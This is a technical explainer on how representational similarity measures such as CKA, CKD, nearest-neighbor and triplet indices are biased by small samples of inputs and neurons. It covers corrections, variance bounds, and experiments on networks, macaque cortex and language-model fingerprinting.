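In simulations where two models predicted the data equally well, the resulting tests kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%. Plain bootstrap tests gave too many false positives with fewer than 20 subjects. The method measures how much a score varies, so it can't correct a bias that every resampled dataset shares, including the loss from recording too few neurons.

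### Mutual nearest neighbors

Local measures depend only on which inputs lie close together. For each input, mutual nearest neighbors finds the k closest other inputs in each system and computes the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over inputs.

If the systems are unrelated, each of A's k neighbors has probability k/(P − 1) of being on B's list, so this is the chance score. With k = 10, it is about 0.05 for 200 inputs and 0.01 for 1,000. It doesn't depend on the number of neurons, which is why *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* favors such scores for comparing models of different widths.

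The choice of k can change the score from 0 to 1. In the cats and dogs example, the black cat's nearest neighbor is the white cat in network A and the black dog in network B. Every other photograph has the same mismatch, so the score is 0 with k = 1. With k = 2, each photograph has the same two nearest neighbors in both networks, so the score is 1. Adding inputs while keeping k fixed also changes what the score measures, because the nearest ten of 10,000 images are much more alike than the nearest ten of 200.

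The score doesn't depend on the order of the neighbors or on anything outside the list. Soares and colleagues construct three tight clusters of points and move one cluster far across the space. If k is one less than the size of a cluster, each point keeps the same neighbors and the score stays at 1, even though the overall arrangement has changed. Shuffling points within a cluster can also leave the score at 1. CKA also approaches 1 under this shuffling when the clusters are very far apart.

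Neuron sampling can distort neighborhood measures even when their chance level doesn't depend on width. With N random mixtures of a population, each squared distance has a relative error of about √(2/N), or 20% for 50 neurons. Neighbors whose distances differ by less than this easily swap ranks, so a small recording misses some of the true neighbors. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that neighborhood measures have no counterpart to the bias corrections for CKA.

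### Triplets and quadruplets

Soares and colleagues propose two scores that compare the order of distances at all scales. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the fraction of triplets of different inputs for which both systems agree on whether the second or third input is closer to the first. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) is the fraction of sets of four different inputs for which both systems agree on which of two separate pairs is closer together.

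Unrelated systems agree half the time, so the chance score is 1/2 for any number of inputs or neurons, as long as ties are rare. In the cats and dogs example, the white cat is closer to the black cat in one network and the black dog is closer in the other, but the white dog is farthest in both. The same pattern holds from every photograph, so the networks agree on two of every three comparisons and the TSI is 2/3.

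QSI can detect changes that TSI misses. Suppose two points are at 0 and 1, and two others are far away, 2 apart. Moving the distant points so that they are 1 apart preserves the order of distances from every point, so TSI is 1. But the distance within each pair is now the same, and QSI falls to 1/3.

Both indices average over sets of distinct inputs, so they are U-statistics and have no bias from too few inputs. Unlike CKA, they don't divide one estimate by another, so no bias from a ratio remains. Soares and colleagues prove that large errors become exponentially unlikely as inputs are added. The standard bound of this type, due to Hoeffding, is

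$$\Pr\left(|\hat\theta-\theta|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le2\exp\left(-2\left\lfloor\frac Pm\right\rfloor\varepsilon^2\right)$$

where θ is the true index, m is 3 for TSI and 4 for QSI, and the brackets mean rounding down. It guarantees with 95% confidence that a TSI from 1,000 inputs lies within 0.07 of the true value, and one from 200 inputs within 0.17. These margins are wide for a score whose useful range runs from 0.5 to 1, though typical errors should be smaller.

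A separate bound shows that about 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate the full score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the dataset is. This bound covers only the error from skipping triplets. A score computed from every triplet among 200 images would still be uncertain because there are only 200 images.

The indices are also robust to a few extreme points. When Soares and colleagues displaced 2% of 1,000 points by increasing amounts, TSI stayed near 0.94, while CKA and mutual nearest neighbors eventually fell almost to 0.

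Soares and colleagues also compared images with text labels in three sizes of CLIP, a model that links pictures and text. TSI and QSI rose with model size, but CKA fell from the medium to the large model. They attribute the fall to CKA's sensitivity to width, which increases from 512 to 768 dimensions. Bias from too few inputs would normally raise a wider model's score, so it probably doesn't explain the drop.

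None of these guarantees applies to samples with too few neurons. Errors in the distances can reverse the order of two nearly equal distances, which pulls the indices toward 1/2. For roughly Gaussian responses, QSI is about 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π, where c is CKA. Two samples of 200 neurons each from one population with γ = 300 have an input-corrected CKA of about 0.40, so their QSI would be about 0.63 instead of 1.

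### Bias and corrections by measure

The table assumes noise-free responses and takes the complete population as the target. For SVCCA, D_A and D_B are the numbers of retained components.

| Measure | Score of unrelated systems | Too few inputs | Too few neurons | Available correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | max(N_A, N_B)/(P − 1) | Raise it | Lower it if both sides are samples | Tests for independence, but no standard estimator |
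| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | max(D_A, D_B)/(P − 1) | Raise it | Lower it | Truncation, if few components hold most of the variance |
| PWCCA | Similar to CCA | Raise it | Lower it if both sides are samples | Weighting doesn't correct for either shortage |
| Procrustes similarity, cos θ | About 0.85√(N/P) for equal dimensions and P much larger than N | Raise it | Lower it | Moment estimator, for inputs only |
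| RSA, centered cosine | Same as plug-in CKA | Raise it | Lower it | Corrected CKA estimators |
| RSA, Pearson correlation of distances | 0 | Little bias | Lower it | None standard for neurons |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | k/(P − 1) | Raise the chance score and widen the neighborhood | Lower it | No specific estimator |
| TSI and QSI | 1/2 | No bias | Pull it toward 1/2 | None needed for inputs, none available for neurons |

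## A distance that can be estimated without bias

CKA remains slightly biased even when its three HSIC terms are estimated without bias, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no formula can remove this bias completely. They then study a distance that adds and subtracts the same three terms and can be estimated without bias.

### Why every estimator of CKA is biased

The proof needs only two imaginary brain regions. Every neuron in region A responds only to species. In region B, a share s of the neurons respond only to species and the rest only to color. All neurons have variance 1, so two neurons have a squared covariance of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The three HSIC terms are then s for A with B, 1 for A with itself and s² + (1 − s)² for B with itself, which gives

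$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+(1-s)^2}}$$

A laboratory that records one neuron from B can learn only whether that neuron responds to species or to color. Whatever estimator it uses, its estimates will average some value t₁ when the neuron responds to species and some value t₀ when it responds to color. The average over many laboratories is st₁ + (1 − s)t₀, a straight line in s. True CKA is a curved function of s, so no choice of t₀ and t₁ can match it for every s.

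With two neurons, the average becomes s²t₂ + 2s(1 − s)t₁ + (1 − s)²t₀, a quadratic in s, where each subscript is now the number of species neurons found. With N neurons, the average is a polynomial in s of degree at most N, regardless of the number of photographs.

CKA is not a polynomial in s. If a polynomial R(s) equaled CKA, then R(s)²(2s² − 2s + 1) would equal s². The right side has degree 2, so R would have to be constant, but CKA rises from 0 to 1 as s does. The same two regions show that the squared Procrustes distance, which is 2 − 2√s here, has no unbiased estimator either.

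The argument predates CKA's use on neural networks. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) applies it to the Fréchet inception distance, a common score for image generators, and credits the reasoning to Bickel and Lehmann (1969). *MMD-B-Fair* (2022) applies it to a squared distance divided by a square root, a ratio much like CKA.

The theorem rules out zero bias but not small bias. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) points out that polynomials can approximate a continuous curve as closely as one likes. In the example, a laboratory with two neurons could report 0 for two color neurons, 0.91 for one of each and 1 for two species neurons, and its average would always be within about 0.09 of the true CKA. The theorem alone is therefore a weak reason to give up CKA, especially since the input-and-neuron-corrected estimator had little bias in the tests on cortex.

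### The same three terms as a squared distance

The centered kernel distance, CKD, compares two Gram matrices by subtraction. With each matrix divided by its number of neurons,

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)+\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$$

CKD² is the average squared difference between matching entries of the two Gram matrices. For the cats and dogs, the self-terms are 17/4 = 4.25 each and the cross-term is 8/4 = 2, so CKD² is 4.25 + 4.25 − 2 × 2 = 4.5. Identical Gram matrices have a distance of 0.

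*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) interprets the distance as the average disagreement between two networks' predictions. Each photograph is given a random target number, and each network predicts the targets with a weighted sum of its neurons' responses. Each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance with the targets, which is the best choice when only large weights are penalized. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the squared difference between the two networks' predictions, summed over photographs and averaged over random targets, is exactly the plug-in CKD². CKA is the normalized agreement between the same predictions. Most random targets correspond to no task that an animal or a network would perform, so a large distance doesn't mean the two systems differ on the tasks that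 matter.

To estimate CKD² without bias, Xiong and colleagues replace each term with an estimator from the earlier sections. The cross-term pairs neurons from separate samples, so it needs only Song's correction. The self-terms also need the correction that skips each neuron's pairing with itself:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}^2=\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_C(X)+\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_C(Y)-\frac{2}{N_AN_B}\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_S(XX^\top,YY^\top)$$

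The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the estimate of squared CKD is unbiased with at least two neurons and at least four inputs. Taking its square root to estimate CKD would introduce bias again, which is why the theory concerns the squared distance.

The cats-and-dogs example has four photographs and two neurons, just enough to use the formula. The corrected self-terms are −5.33 each and the corrected cross-term is −0.33, so the estimate is −5.33 − 5.33 + 0.67 = −10, even though a squared distance cannot be negative. An unbiased estimator can be this far off in a single small experiment, so its variance matters as much as its bias.

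### How quickly the error shrinks

The main theorem of Xiong and colleagues limits the variance of the estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}^2\right)\le C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,e+e^2\right),\qquad e=\frac1P+\frac1{N_A}+\frac1{N_B}$$

The constant C depends on how extreme the responses get, as measured by the fourth power of each neuron's deviation from its average response, averaged over neurons and then maximized over inputs.

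The proof bounds the variance by counting overlaps between the terms of the estimator. The estimator averages many terms, each of which uses two neurons from A, two from B and four inputs. Terms that share no neurons or inputs are independent, so only pairs that overlap add to the variance. Two randomly chosen terms share one neuron from A with probability about 4/N_A, one from B with probability about 4/N_B, and one input with probability about 16/P. These single overlaps produce the CKD²e part of the bound. Pairs that share two or more items are much rarer and produce the e² part.

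Single overlaps matter less when the two representations are similar. A shared neuron makes two terms vary together only if drawing a different neuron would change both terms, averaged over everything else. That average change depends on the difference between the two population Gram matrices, and it is zero when the matrices are identical. The same is true of a shared input.

The typical error therefore shrinks like √e for clearly different representations, so halving it takes about four times as many inputs and neurons. For identical representations, the error shrinks like e, so twice as many are enough.

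For smaller distances, the bound on the absolute error is smaller, but the error can be larger relative to the distance, which makes small distances harder to tell from zero. For illustration, set C to 1. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons per system, e is 0.03. If CKD² is 1, the bound allows a typical error of about 0.18, or 18% of the distance. If CKD² is 0.01, the bound allows a typical error of about 0.035, which is more than three times the distance.

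The constant C in the proof can be as large as 65,536 even when all responses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is too loose to use for error bars. Xiong and colleagues recommend bootstrapping over inputs and neurons together instead. Schütt and colleagues found that a plain bootstrap over two factors counts measurement noise three times, so the bootstrap over inputs and neurons may need a similar correction. It also becomes unreliable when the distance is near zero, where a permutation test works better.

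#### Why the dimension of the inputs drops out

Photographs can vary in an enormous number of ways, and many estimation problems become hopeless in such spaces. One of them is predicting how a single neuron would respond to any possible photograph. With D dimensions of variation and a smoothness parameter β, the error of that prediction shrinks only as

$$\left(\frac1P\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$$

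If β is 1, halving the error takes about three times as many photographs for one dimension and 64 times as many for ten.

CKD is an average over random inputs and neurons, so estimating it doesn't require predicting responses to unseen photographs. The error of an average depends on the number of samples and the spread of the values. The dimension could therefore affect the error only through C, and it doesn't if responses have fixed limits, as firing rates do.

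The true distance can still depend on the dimension. CKD belongs to a family of distances between distributions called maximum mean discrepancies. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows that a popular member of this family can shrink toward zero as the dimension grows, even when another measure of the difference between distributions stays constant. If CKD behaves similarly, differences would be harder to detect in high-dimensional data, even though the rate is unchanged.

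### Dividing effort between inputs and neurons

When both systems have N neurons, Xiong and colleagues compare experimental designs by the sum 1/P + 1/N, leaving out constant factors. Once the two fractions differ by much, the larger one makes up most of the sum.

| Inputs | Neurons per system | Responses per system | 1/P + 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 2,000,000 | 0.050 |
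| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.011 |

An experiment with 100 inputs and 100 neurons estimates the distance more accurately than one with 1,000 inputs and 20 neurons, even though it records half as many responses. Adding 99,000 inputs to the second experiment would barely improve its estimate.

The resulting advice is to keep the two numbers about equal, unless one costs much more than the other. For a fixed budget, 1/P + 1/N is smallest when

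$$\frac PN=\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of one more neuron}}{\text{cost of one more input}}}$$

If a neuron costs 100 times as much as a photograph, the best design has ten photographs per neuron. In practice, surgeons fix the number of electrodes before the experiment starts, so showing more photographs is worthwhile until 1/P is small compared with 1/N. For 300 electrodes, going from 300 photographs to 1,000 lowers 1/P + 1/N from 0.0067 to 0.0043. Using 22,248 photographs, the number that Papale and colleagues showed once each, lowers it only to 0.0034.

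Using equal numbers of inputs and neurons is a rule of thumb, because the proof gives a shared input four times the weight of a shared neuron. If both kinds of overlap had the same effect on the estimate, the best split of a fixed number of responses would be two inputs per neuron. In practice, the effects differ from one pair of systems to another.

### Experiments with networks and monkeys

The first test used random networks with one hidden layer, for which Xiong and colleagues could calculate the true CKD. The inputs were random points on a sphere in 10, 100 or 1,000 dimensions. More dimensions did not slow the fall in variance. With large samples, the variance divided by CKD² was lower in more dimensions, because the two networks' representations were closer together and the estimates entered the faster regime.

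In this regime the variance fell roughly as 1/(PN), not as 1/P + 1/N. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit, but it weakens the advice to use equal numbers of inputs and neurons. Under a 1/(PN) rule only the total number of responses matters, so 1,000 inputs with 20 neurons would give a lower variance than 100 inputs with 100 neurons. The argument for equal numbers is therefore strongest when the representations clearly differ.

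The next test used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with different amounts of noise added to their layers. The variance followed the 1/P + 1/N pattern both for ImageNet photographs and for pictures of objects on white backgrounds, which the networks had not seen in training. The networks all had the same architecture and made only two passes through the training data, so they are a narrow sample of trained networks.

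The recordings of Papale and colleagues showed the same pattern for V1, V4 and IT. It held for comparisons between the two monkeys, between regions, and between monkeys and networks, and for photographs of only animals or only food. In contrast, CKA's variance changed with P and N differently across settings.

Dividing the variance by CKD² gave similar values for all three brain regions. The estimated quantity is CKD², so its squared proportional error is the variance divided by CKD⁴. If the variance is proportional to CKD², the proportional error is therefore larger where CKD is smaller. The similar values don't support Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that the proportional error is the same in every region.

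#### Ranking ten systems

Researchers often care more about which systems are closest than about any single distance. Xiong and colleagues compared ten systems: four trained networks and three brain regions in each of two monkeys. Kendall's τ measures how well a small sample reproduces the order of the 45 distances between them. It is the share of pairs of distances in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

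The experiment used 10, 33, 100 or 1,000 photographs and 10, 33, 100 or 1,000 neurons, and averaged τ over 128 random draws for each combination. Balanced samples did about as well as, or better than, samples with ten times as many photographs but fewer neurons, or the reverse. This is useful support for the advice because it concerns a result that researchers would report.

τ was lower for CKA than for CKD, particularly with small samples. Xiong and colleagues explain that CKA must also estimate the size of each representation in order to divide by it, which adds error. They suggest too that differences in size are informative. There is a less flattering possibility. Electrode voltages and network activations have unrelated units, and a large difference in size is easy to detect from a few neurons. CKD's ranking could then be easier to recover without being a better description of what the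 systems represent.

### Noise that neurons share

Independent noise doesn't bias the HSIC estimates, so one presentation of each photograph is enough to estimate CKD² without bias. The noise leaves the single-overlap part of the variance unchanged and adds only to the smaller part. But neurons recorded together often share noise, for instance when an animal becomes more alert.

In that case the noise contributes to the covariance between two different neurons. If c is the covariance of their true responses, v the covariance of their noise, and the experimenter averages L presentations of each photograph, the corrected HSIC of the two neurons averages

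$$\left(c+\frac vL\right)^2$$

When c and v are both 0.1, the true value is 0.01. A single presentation gives 0.04 on average, and averaging two presentations gives 0.0225. Adding photographs or neurons doesn't reduce this bias.

Shared noise within each system usually makes the systems look too far apart, because it inflates the self-terms. If the experimenter records both systems simultaneously, as with two regions of one brain, noise shared between them can also inflate the cross-term and make the systems look too close.

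The split-trial estimator needs only two presentations to remove the bias. It multiplies one neuron's responses in the first presentation by another neuron's responses in the second, then swaps the presentations and averages the two results. Noise from different presentations is independent, so the estimate for the two neurons in the example averages 0.01. When the systems come from separate animals, only the self-terms need splitting, and the cross-term can use responses averaged across presentations. In simulations with correlated noise, the standard estimator's bias grew as the correlation became stronger, and the split-trial estimator removed it.

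Showing each photograph twice may make the estimate only slightly worse. With 100 neurons per system and time for 2,000 presentations, showing 1,000 photographs twice instead of 2,000 once raises 1/P + 1/N only from 0.0105 to 0.011. Shared noise does add some variance, which shrinks as the number of photographs grows but doesn't vanish when the two representations are identical. The method also assumes that the neurons' true responses don't drift between presentations.

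The macaque experiments used the photographs that the monkeys saw only once. Because neurons in these recordings share fluctuations, the estimated distances between the monkeys' neural representations are probably somewhat too large.

### Repairing a table of distances

When several systems are compared, errors in the separate estimates can make the distances inconsistent. A squared distance may be negative, or the distance from A to C may exceed the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. Xiong and colleagues fix all the distances together, starting from a matrix G with the corrected self-terms on its diagonal and the corrected cross-terms elsewhere.

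For two systems, the estimates might be

$$\widehat G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.2\\1.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which gives a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 2.4 = −0.4. The eigenvalues of this table are 2.2 and −0.2, but the true table can't have negative eigenvalues. The repair sets −0.2 to zero and rebuilds the table from its eigenvectors. Every entry becomes 1.1, and the distance becomes 0.

The repaired table is at least as close to the true one as the original was, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. But the repair introduces a small bias, because it raises impossible estimates without lowering others to compensate.

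It also assigns each system a position in an ordinary space, where the straight-line distances between systems exactly match the repaired distances. Researchers can use standard clustering or regression methods on these positions. Procrustes distance and the angle whose cosine is CKA also satisfy the triangle inequality, but in general straight-line distances can match them only approximately.

### The objection about scale

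CKD depends on the scale of each network's responses. Doubling every response in network A quadruples its Gram matrix, so the squared distance between A and its scaled copy is 3² × 4.25, or about 38. The squared distance between A and B, which emphasize different things, is only 4.5. The CKD between a brain and a network would also depend on whether the electrode recordings are in microvolts or millivolts.

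Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the objection, leave normalization to future work and recommend using several measures together. The obvious normalization, dividing each Gram matrix by the square root of its self-term, brings back the original problem. CKD² becomes 2 − 2 CKA, so an unbiased estimator of the normalized CKD² would also give an unbiased estimator of CKA, and none exists.

Giving every neuron a variance of 1 removes the dependence on units but not on dimensionality. The self-terms are then 1/γ_A and 1/γ_B, so

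$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\frac1{\gamma_A}+\frac1{\gamma_B}-\frac{2\,\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\gamma_A\gamma_B}}$$

Two systems with a participation ratio of 10 and a CKA of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.02. Two unrelated systems with a participation ratio of 300 have a squared distance of about 0.007, so they would seem closer. Anyone who compares distances across brain regions or layers should therefore report the participation ratios too.

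The triplet and quadruplet indices of Soares and colleagues do not depend on scale, yet they have unbiased estimators when the inputs are a sample and the neurons are not. Unlike CKD, they have no correction for having few neurons.

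## Artificial networks whose neurons are all observed

An experimenter can record every unit in a layer of an artificial network. Measuring how alike two particular layers are then requires no correction for having few neurons. But if the two layers serve as examples of what an architecture and a training procedure produce, their units are a sample even when all of them are recorded.

### Two layers, or the process that produced them

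When the two layers themselves are the subject, only the inputs are a sample. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) proves that plug-in CKA then converges, as inputs are added, to

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert\Sigma_{AB}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Sigma_{AA}\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_{BB}\rVert_F}$$

Here Σ_AB holds the true covariances between the units of A and those of B, and ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each unit's covariance with itself belongs in Σ_AA because the unit is part of the layer. The neuron correction would remove this term and therefore estimate a different quantity.

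Xiong and colleagues instead treat each unit as a random draw from a probability distribution over possible response functions. The population value is then the CKA of two infinitely wide layers.

Suppose two layers of 100 units each come from the same process, every unit has variance 1, and the process has a participation ratio of γ = 100. Two different units then have a squared covariance of 0.01 on average, whether or not they are in the same layer. In each layer's self-term, one in 100 pairs a unit with itself and contributes 1, so the self-term is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. With unlimited inputs, the CKA of the two layers is 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.50. In wider layers, these self-pairs are a smaller fraction of all pairs, and CKA approaches 1.

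Both values are correct. The two layers contain different random selections of response functions, and 0.50 describes how much their geometry differs as a result. The value of 1 means that the same process produced both layers. The neuron correction is appropriate only for questions about that process.

Two layers of 1,000 units from the process in this example would have a CKA of about 0.91, so CKA can be higher between wide networks than between narrow ones even when width has not changed what they learned.

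A process describes the first layer of an untrained network exactly, because the incoming weights of its units are independent random draws. Training adjusts all the units together, and a layer twice as wide might learn different features rather than more features of the same kind. For trained networks, the corrected score therefore extrapolates to widths at which nobody has trained a network.

#### Using only some of the units

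Researchers sometimes keep a random subset of units to save memory, or to compare layers at equal width. If they want the score of the complete layers, the plug-in self-term gives too much weight to units paired with themselves, and the neuron correction gives these pairs no weight at all. The right weight is 1/N, where N is the width of the complete layer:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_{\text{layer}}=\frac1N\,\bar h+\left(1-\frac1N\right)\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_C(X)$$

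In this formula, X is the table for the sampled units, and h̄ is the average of each sampled unit's input-corrected HSIC with itself.

If the researcher instead uses random mixtures of all the units, and draws separate mixtures for the two layers, the ordinary neuron correction gives the complete layer's value. Two independent mixtures both include every unit, so their average squared covariance already includes the pairs that match a unit with itself.

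The table applies this to the two layers of 100 units, with unlimited inputs.

| What the researcher has | What the researcher wants | Uncorrected score | Correct value | Self-term to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 units of each layer | Similarity of these layers | 0.50 | 0.50 | Uncorrected for neurons |
| All 100 units of each layer | Similarity of the processes | 0.50 | 1 | Neuron-corrected |
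| 20 random units of each layer | Similarity of these layers | 0.17 | 0.50 | Same-unit pairs weighted by 1/100 |
| 20 random mixtures of each layer | Similarity of these layers | 0.14 | 0.50 | Neuron-corrected |

Results from subsets of neurons also depend on the choice of axes, unlike the CKA of complete layers. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) splits one layer's units into random halves and correlates the distances between inputs in the two halves. In one demonstration, rotating a representation so that each axis held a single principal component lowered this correlation from 0.903 to nearly 0, while the CKA between the rotated and unrotated versions stayed at 1.

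### When the order of limits matters

The population value for two processes assumes unlimited inputs and unlimited units. Xiong and colleagues show that CKA can depend on which of the two becomes unlimited first. In their most extreme example, both processes give every input an independent Gaussian response, so no input resembles any other. With each Gram matrix divided by its number of units, N, the HSIC terms for P inputs are about

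$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)\approx\frac1P,\qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\approx\frac1P+\frac1N$$

CKA is about 1/(1 + q), where q = P/N is the ratio of inputs to units. It approaches 1 as the number of units grows with the inputs fixed, and 0 as the number of inputs grows with the units fixed. If there are as many inputs as units, CKA stays at about 0.5 however large both numbers become.

HSIC does not have this problem, because both terms go to 0 in any order. CKA is a ratio of two quantities that both go to 0, so its limit depends on how they approach 0.

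The problem disappears when γ stays finite as inputs are added. The self-term then approaches a positive number, and every order of limits gives the same CKA. Some processes fall in between, with a γ that grows more slowly than the number of inputs. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i, two layers from one process have a CKA of about 0.97 with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and 0.99 with 10,000 of each. Increasing inputs and units together works in this case, but adding inputs alone would still push the score slowly toward 0.

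### Choosing units unevenly

All of this assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter the sample. The lemma in *Contravariance Theory* on biased sampling also gives the size of the error. Let k_j be the centered Gram matrix of unit j alone, and draw s units independently, choosing unit j with probability p_j each time. The average of the drawn matrices, K̂, then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\hat K=K_p=\sum_j p_jk_j,\qquad \mathbb E\,\lVert\hat K-K_p\rVert_F^2=\frac1s\left(\sum_j p_j\lVert k_j\rVert_F^2-\lVert K_p\rVert_F^2\right)$$

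If all units have the same probability and variance, the squared error relative to ‖K_p‖² is (γ − 1)/s, the same ratio as in the neuron-bias formula. With unequal probabilities, the error shrinks just as fast, but K_p weights the units incorrectly.

Researchers can easily sample units unevenly by accident, for example by keeping only the most active ones. This is also a risk in topographic networks, whose designers place units on a simulated sheet so that neighbors respond alike. *Contravariance Theory* gives an example for representational similarity analysis that also applies to CKA. If a layer has four equally strong groups of units whose Gram matrices have no alignment with one another, a sample from only one group has a CKA of 1/√4 = 0.5 with the complete layer, however many units the sample contains. Researchers who know each unit's sampling probability p_j can weight the sampled units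 by 1/p_j, but this makes the estimates noisier and cannot recover a group they never sampled.

Even when every neuron is recorded, how much each feature counts toward CKA is partly arbitrary, because a layer can contain copies of the same unit. Suppose one layer has ten identical units that respond to species and one that responds to color, while another has one for species and ten for color, all with equal variance. If the next layer's weights compensate for the copies, both networks compute the same function, yet the CKA between the two layers is only 20/101, or about 0.20. No sampling correction applies, because no data are missing.

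### Two current uses

#### Tracing stolen language models

Developers use model fingerprinting to check whether someone built a language model from their weights. This check concerns two particular models, so the only sampling problem is having few inputs. One method, REEF, uses CKA to compare the models' internal responses to 200 test prompts and classifies models that score below 0.5 as unrelated.

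In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on random numbers first. Two unrelated Gaussian representations with 200 inputs and 8,192 units scored 0.976, and the input correction lowered the score to 0.001.

Seven pretrained models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another after the correction, although none was derived from another. The same architectures averaged 0.46 with randomly reset weights, which suggests that training accounts for much of the similarity.

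Tang and colleagues then repeated REEF's procedure on 14 models, pairing each base model with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

| Pairs | Average plug-in CKA | Average input-corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Unrelated | 0.718 | 0.646 |

The correction widened the gap between the averages from 0.125 to 0.155, but the two groups still overlapped. One Qwen3 base model scored 0.685 with an unrelated Qwen2.5 model and 0.674 with its instruction-trained version. A difference that small could reverse with another 200 prompts, but either way the score doesn't prove theft.

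The real scores contained less bias than the experiment on random numbers suggests. Correcting the scores lowered the average for unrelated pairs by only 0.07, since real layers use far fewer dimensions than Gaussian noise of the same width. Most of the similarity between unrelated models was real, so a fingerprint needs other evidence. Tang and colleagues propose comparing how each model's responses change from layer to layer.

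#### Networks that compute the same function

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) removed nearly all input bias by using 25,000 ImageNet photographs and the input-corrected estimator. The layers had 1,024 or 2,048 units, so even the plug-in formula would have given unrelated layers a score of at most about 0.08.

As a control, Armenta shuffled the images for one side of each comparison, as Murphy and colleagues had done with brain data. The corrected scores were at most 0.00054. Armenta used only 2,048 images for this control and reported no confidence intervals. However, using fewer images makes it a harder test of bias, because without a correction, two unrelated Gaussian layers of 2,048 units would score 0.50 on 2,048 images.

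The main experiment multiplied each unit's output by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate, which left the network's function unchanged. Yet the average CKA between the original and rescaled layers was 0.91 for ResNet-152, 0.90 for DenseNet-121 and 0.94 for GoogLeNet. CKA between different architectures ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

More images would not bring these scores to 1, because the rescaled layer has a different Gram matrix. Rescaling multiplies each unit's contribution to that matrix by the square of its factor, much as uneven sampling would. If all units had the same variance, the expected score would be about 1/√(1 + 0.8γ/N), which is 0.98 for 2,048 units and γ = 100. The measured scores are lower, perhaps because a few units vary much more than the rest, so their factors affect the score most.

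### When a few directions or inputs decide the score

CKA depends mostly on the principal components with the largest variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that the effect of perturbing one principal component grows with the square of its variance for CKA, but only linearly with its variance for normalized Bures similarity (the cosine of the Procrustes angle θ).

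If a representation's i-th eigenvalue is i^(−1.2), replacing its first pattern with an unrelated pattern of equal strength lowers CKA to 0.28 and Procrustes similarity to 0.82. Replacing the tenth pattern instead lowers them only to 0.997 and 0.989, respectively.

Trained networks can be more extreme. When Raju removed the leading principal component from a representation, its CKA with the original fell to 0.27, which implies that the component made up about 93% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. In *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024), an experiment on ResNet-18 removed components starting with the weakest. CKA showed a larger difference than between two separately initialized networks only after about 99% of the components were removed.

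Kornblith and colleagues defend giving strong patterns heavy weight, arguing that separately trained networks mainly share those patterns. But weak patterns can matter for a network's task. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Ding and colleagues that removing weak patterns from a layer barely changed CKA, even when it significantly lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on that layer.

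#### Dominant images

A dominant pattern may come from very few inputs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied the long runs of nearly identical layers that Nguyen and colleagues had found earlier in large image classifiers. When they projected each image's responses in such a layer onto the layer's first principal component, most projections were small, but some were orders of magnitude larger than the median.

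The images with large projections looked alike, with blue backgrounds for one trained network and white backgrounds for another. This explained why the runs of layers were very similar within a network but very different between networks trained from different starting weights. Removing the most dominant 10% of images eliminated the effect in all three networks tested, and in one, removing 1% was enough.

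The layers shared a strong response to background color, but the high score did not mean that they treated all images alike.

#### One input moved far away

Davari and colleagues work out how far such inputs can push the score. Take a centered representation, leave a fraction ρ of its inputs in place and move all the others the same distance in one direction. As the distance grows, the plug-in CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

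$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where m is the mean response to the unmoved inputs, 𝔼‖x‖² is the average squared length of a response and γ is the participation ratio of the original. Only relative position matters, so moving a single input is the same as setting ρ to 1/P. If that input evokes a response of average size, the limit is √γ/(P − 1). With 10,000 inputs and γ = 25, that is 0.0005, although 9,999 responses are unchanged.

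This limit equals the average score after shuffling. The distant input accounts for nearly all of the altered copy's variance, so the copy has a participation ratio of 1, and the chance formula √(γ_A γ_B)/(P − 1) becomes √γ/(P − 1).

However, with the same numbers and a direction in which other responses hardly vary, the input has to move about 59 times the typical response length to halve CKA. If a hundred inputs move together, each has to move only about 6 times that length. A small group like the blue images is therefore a more realistic threat than a single outlier.

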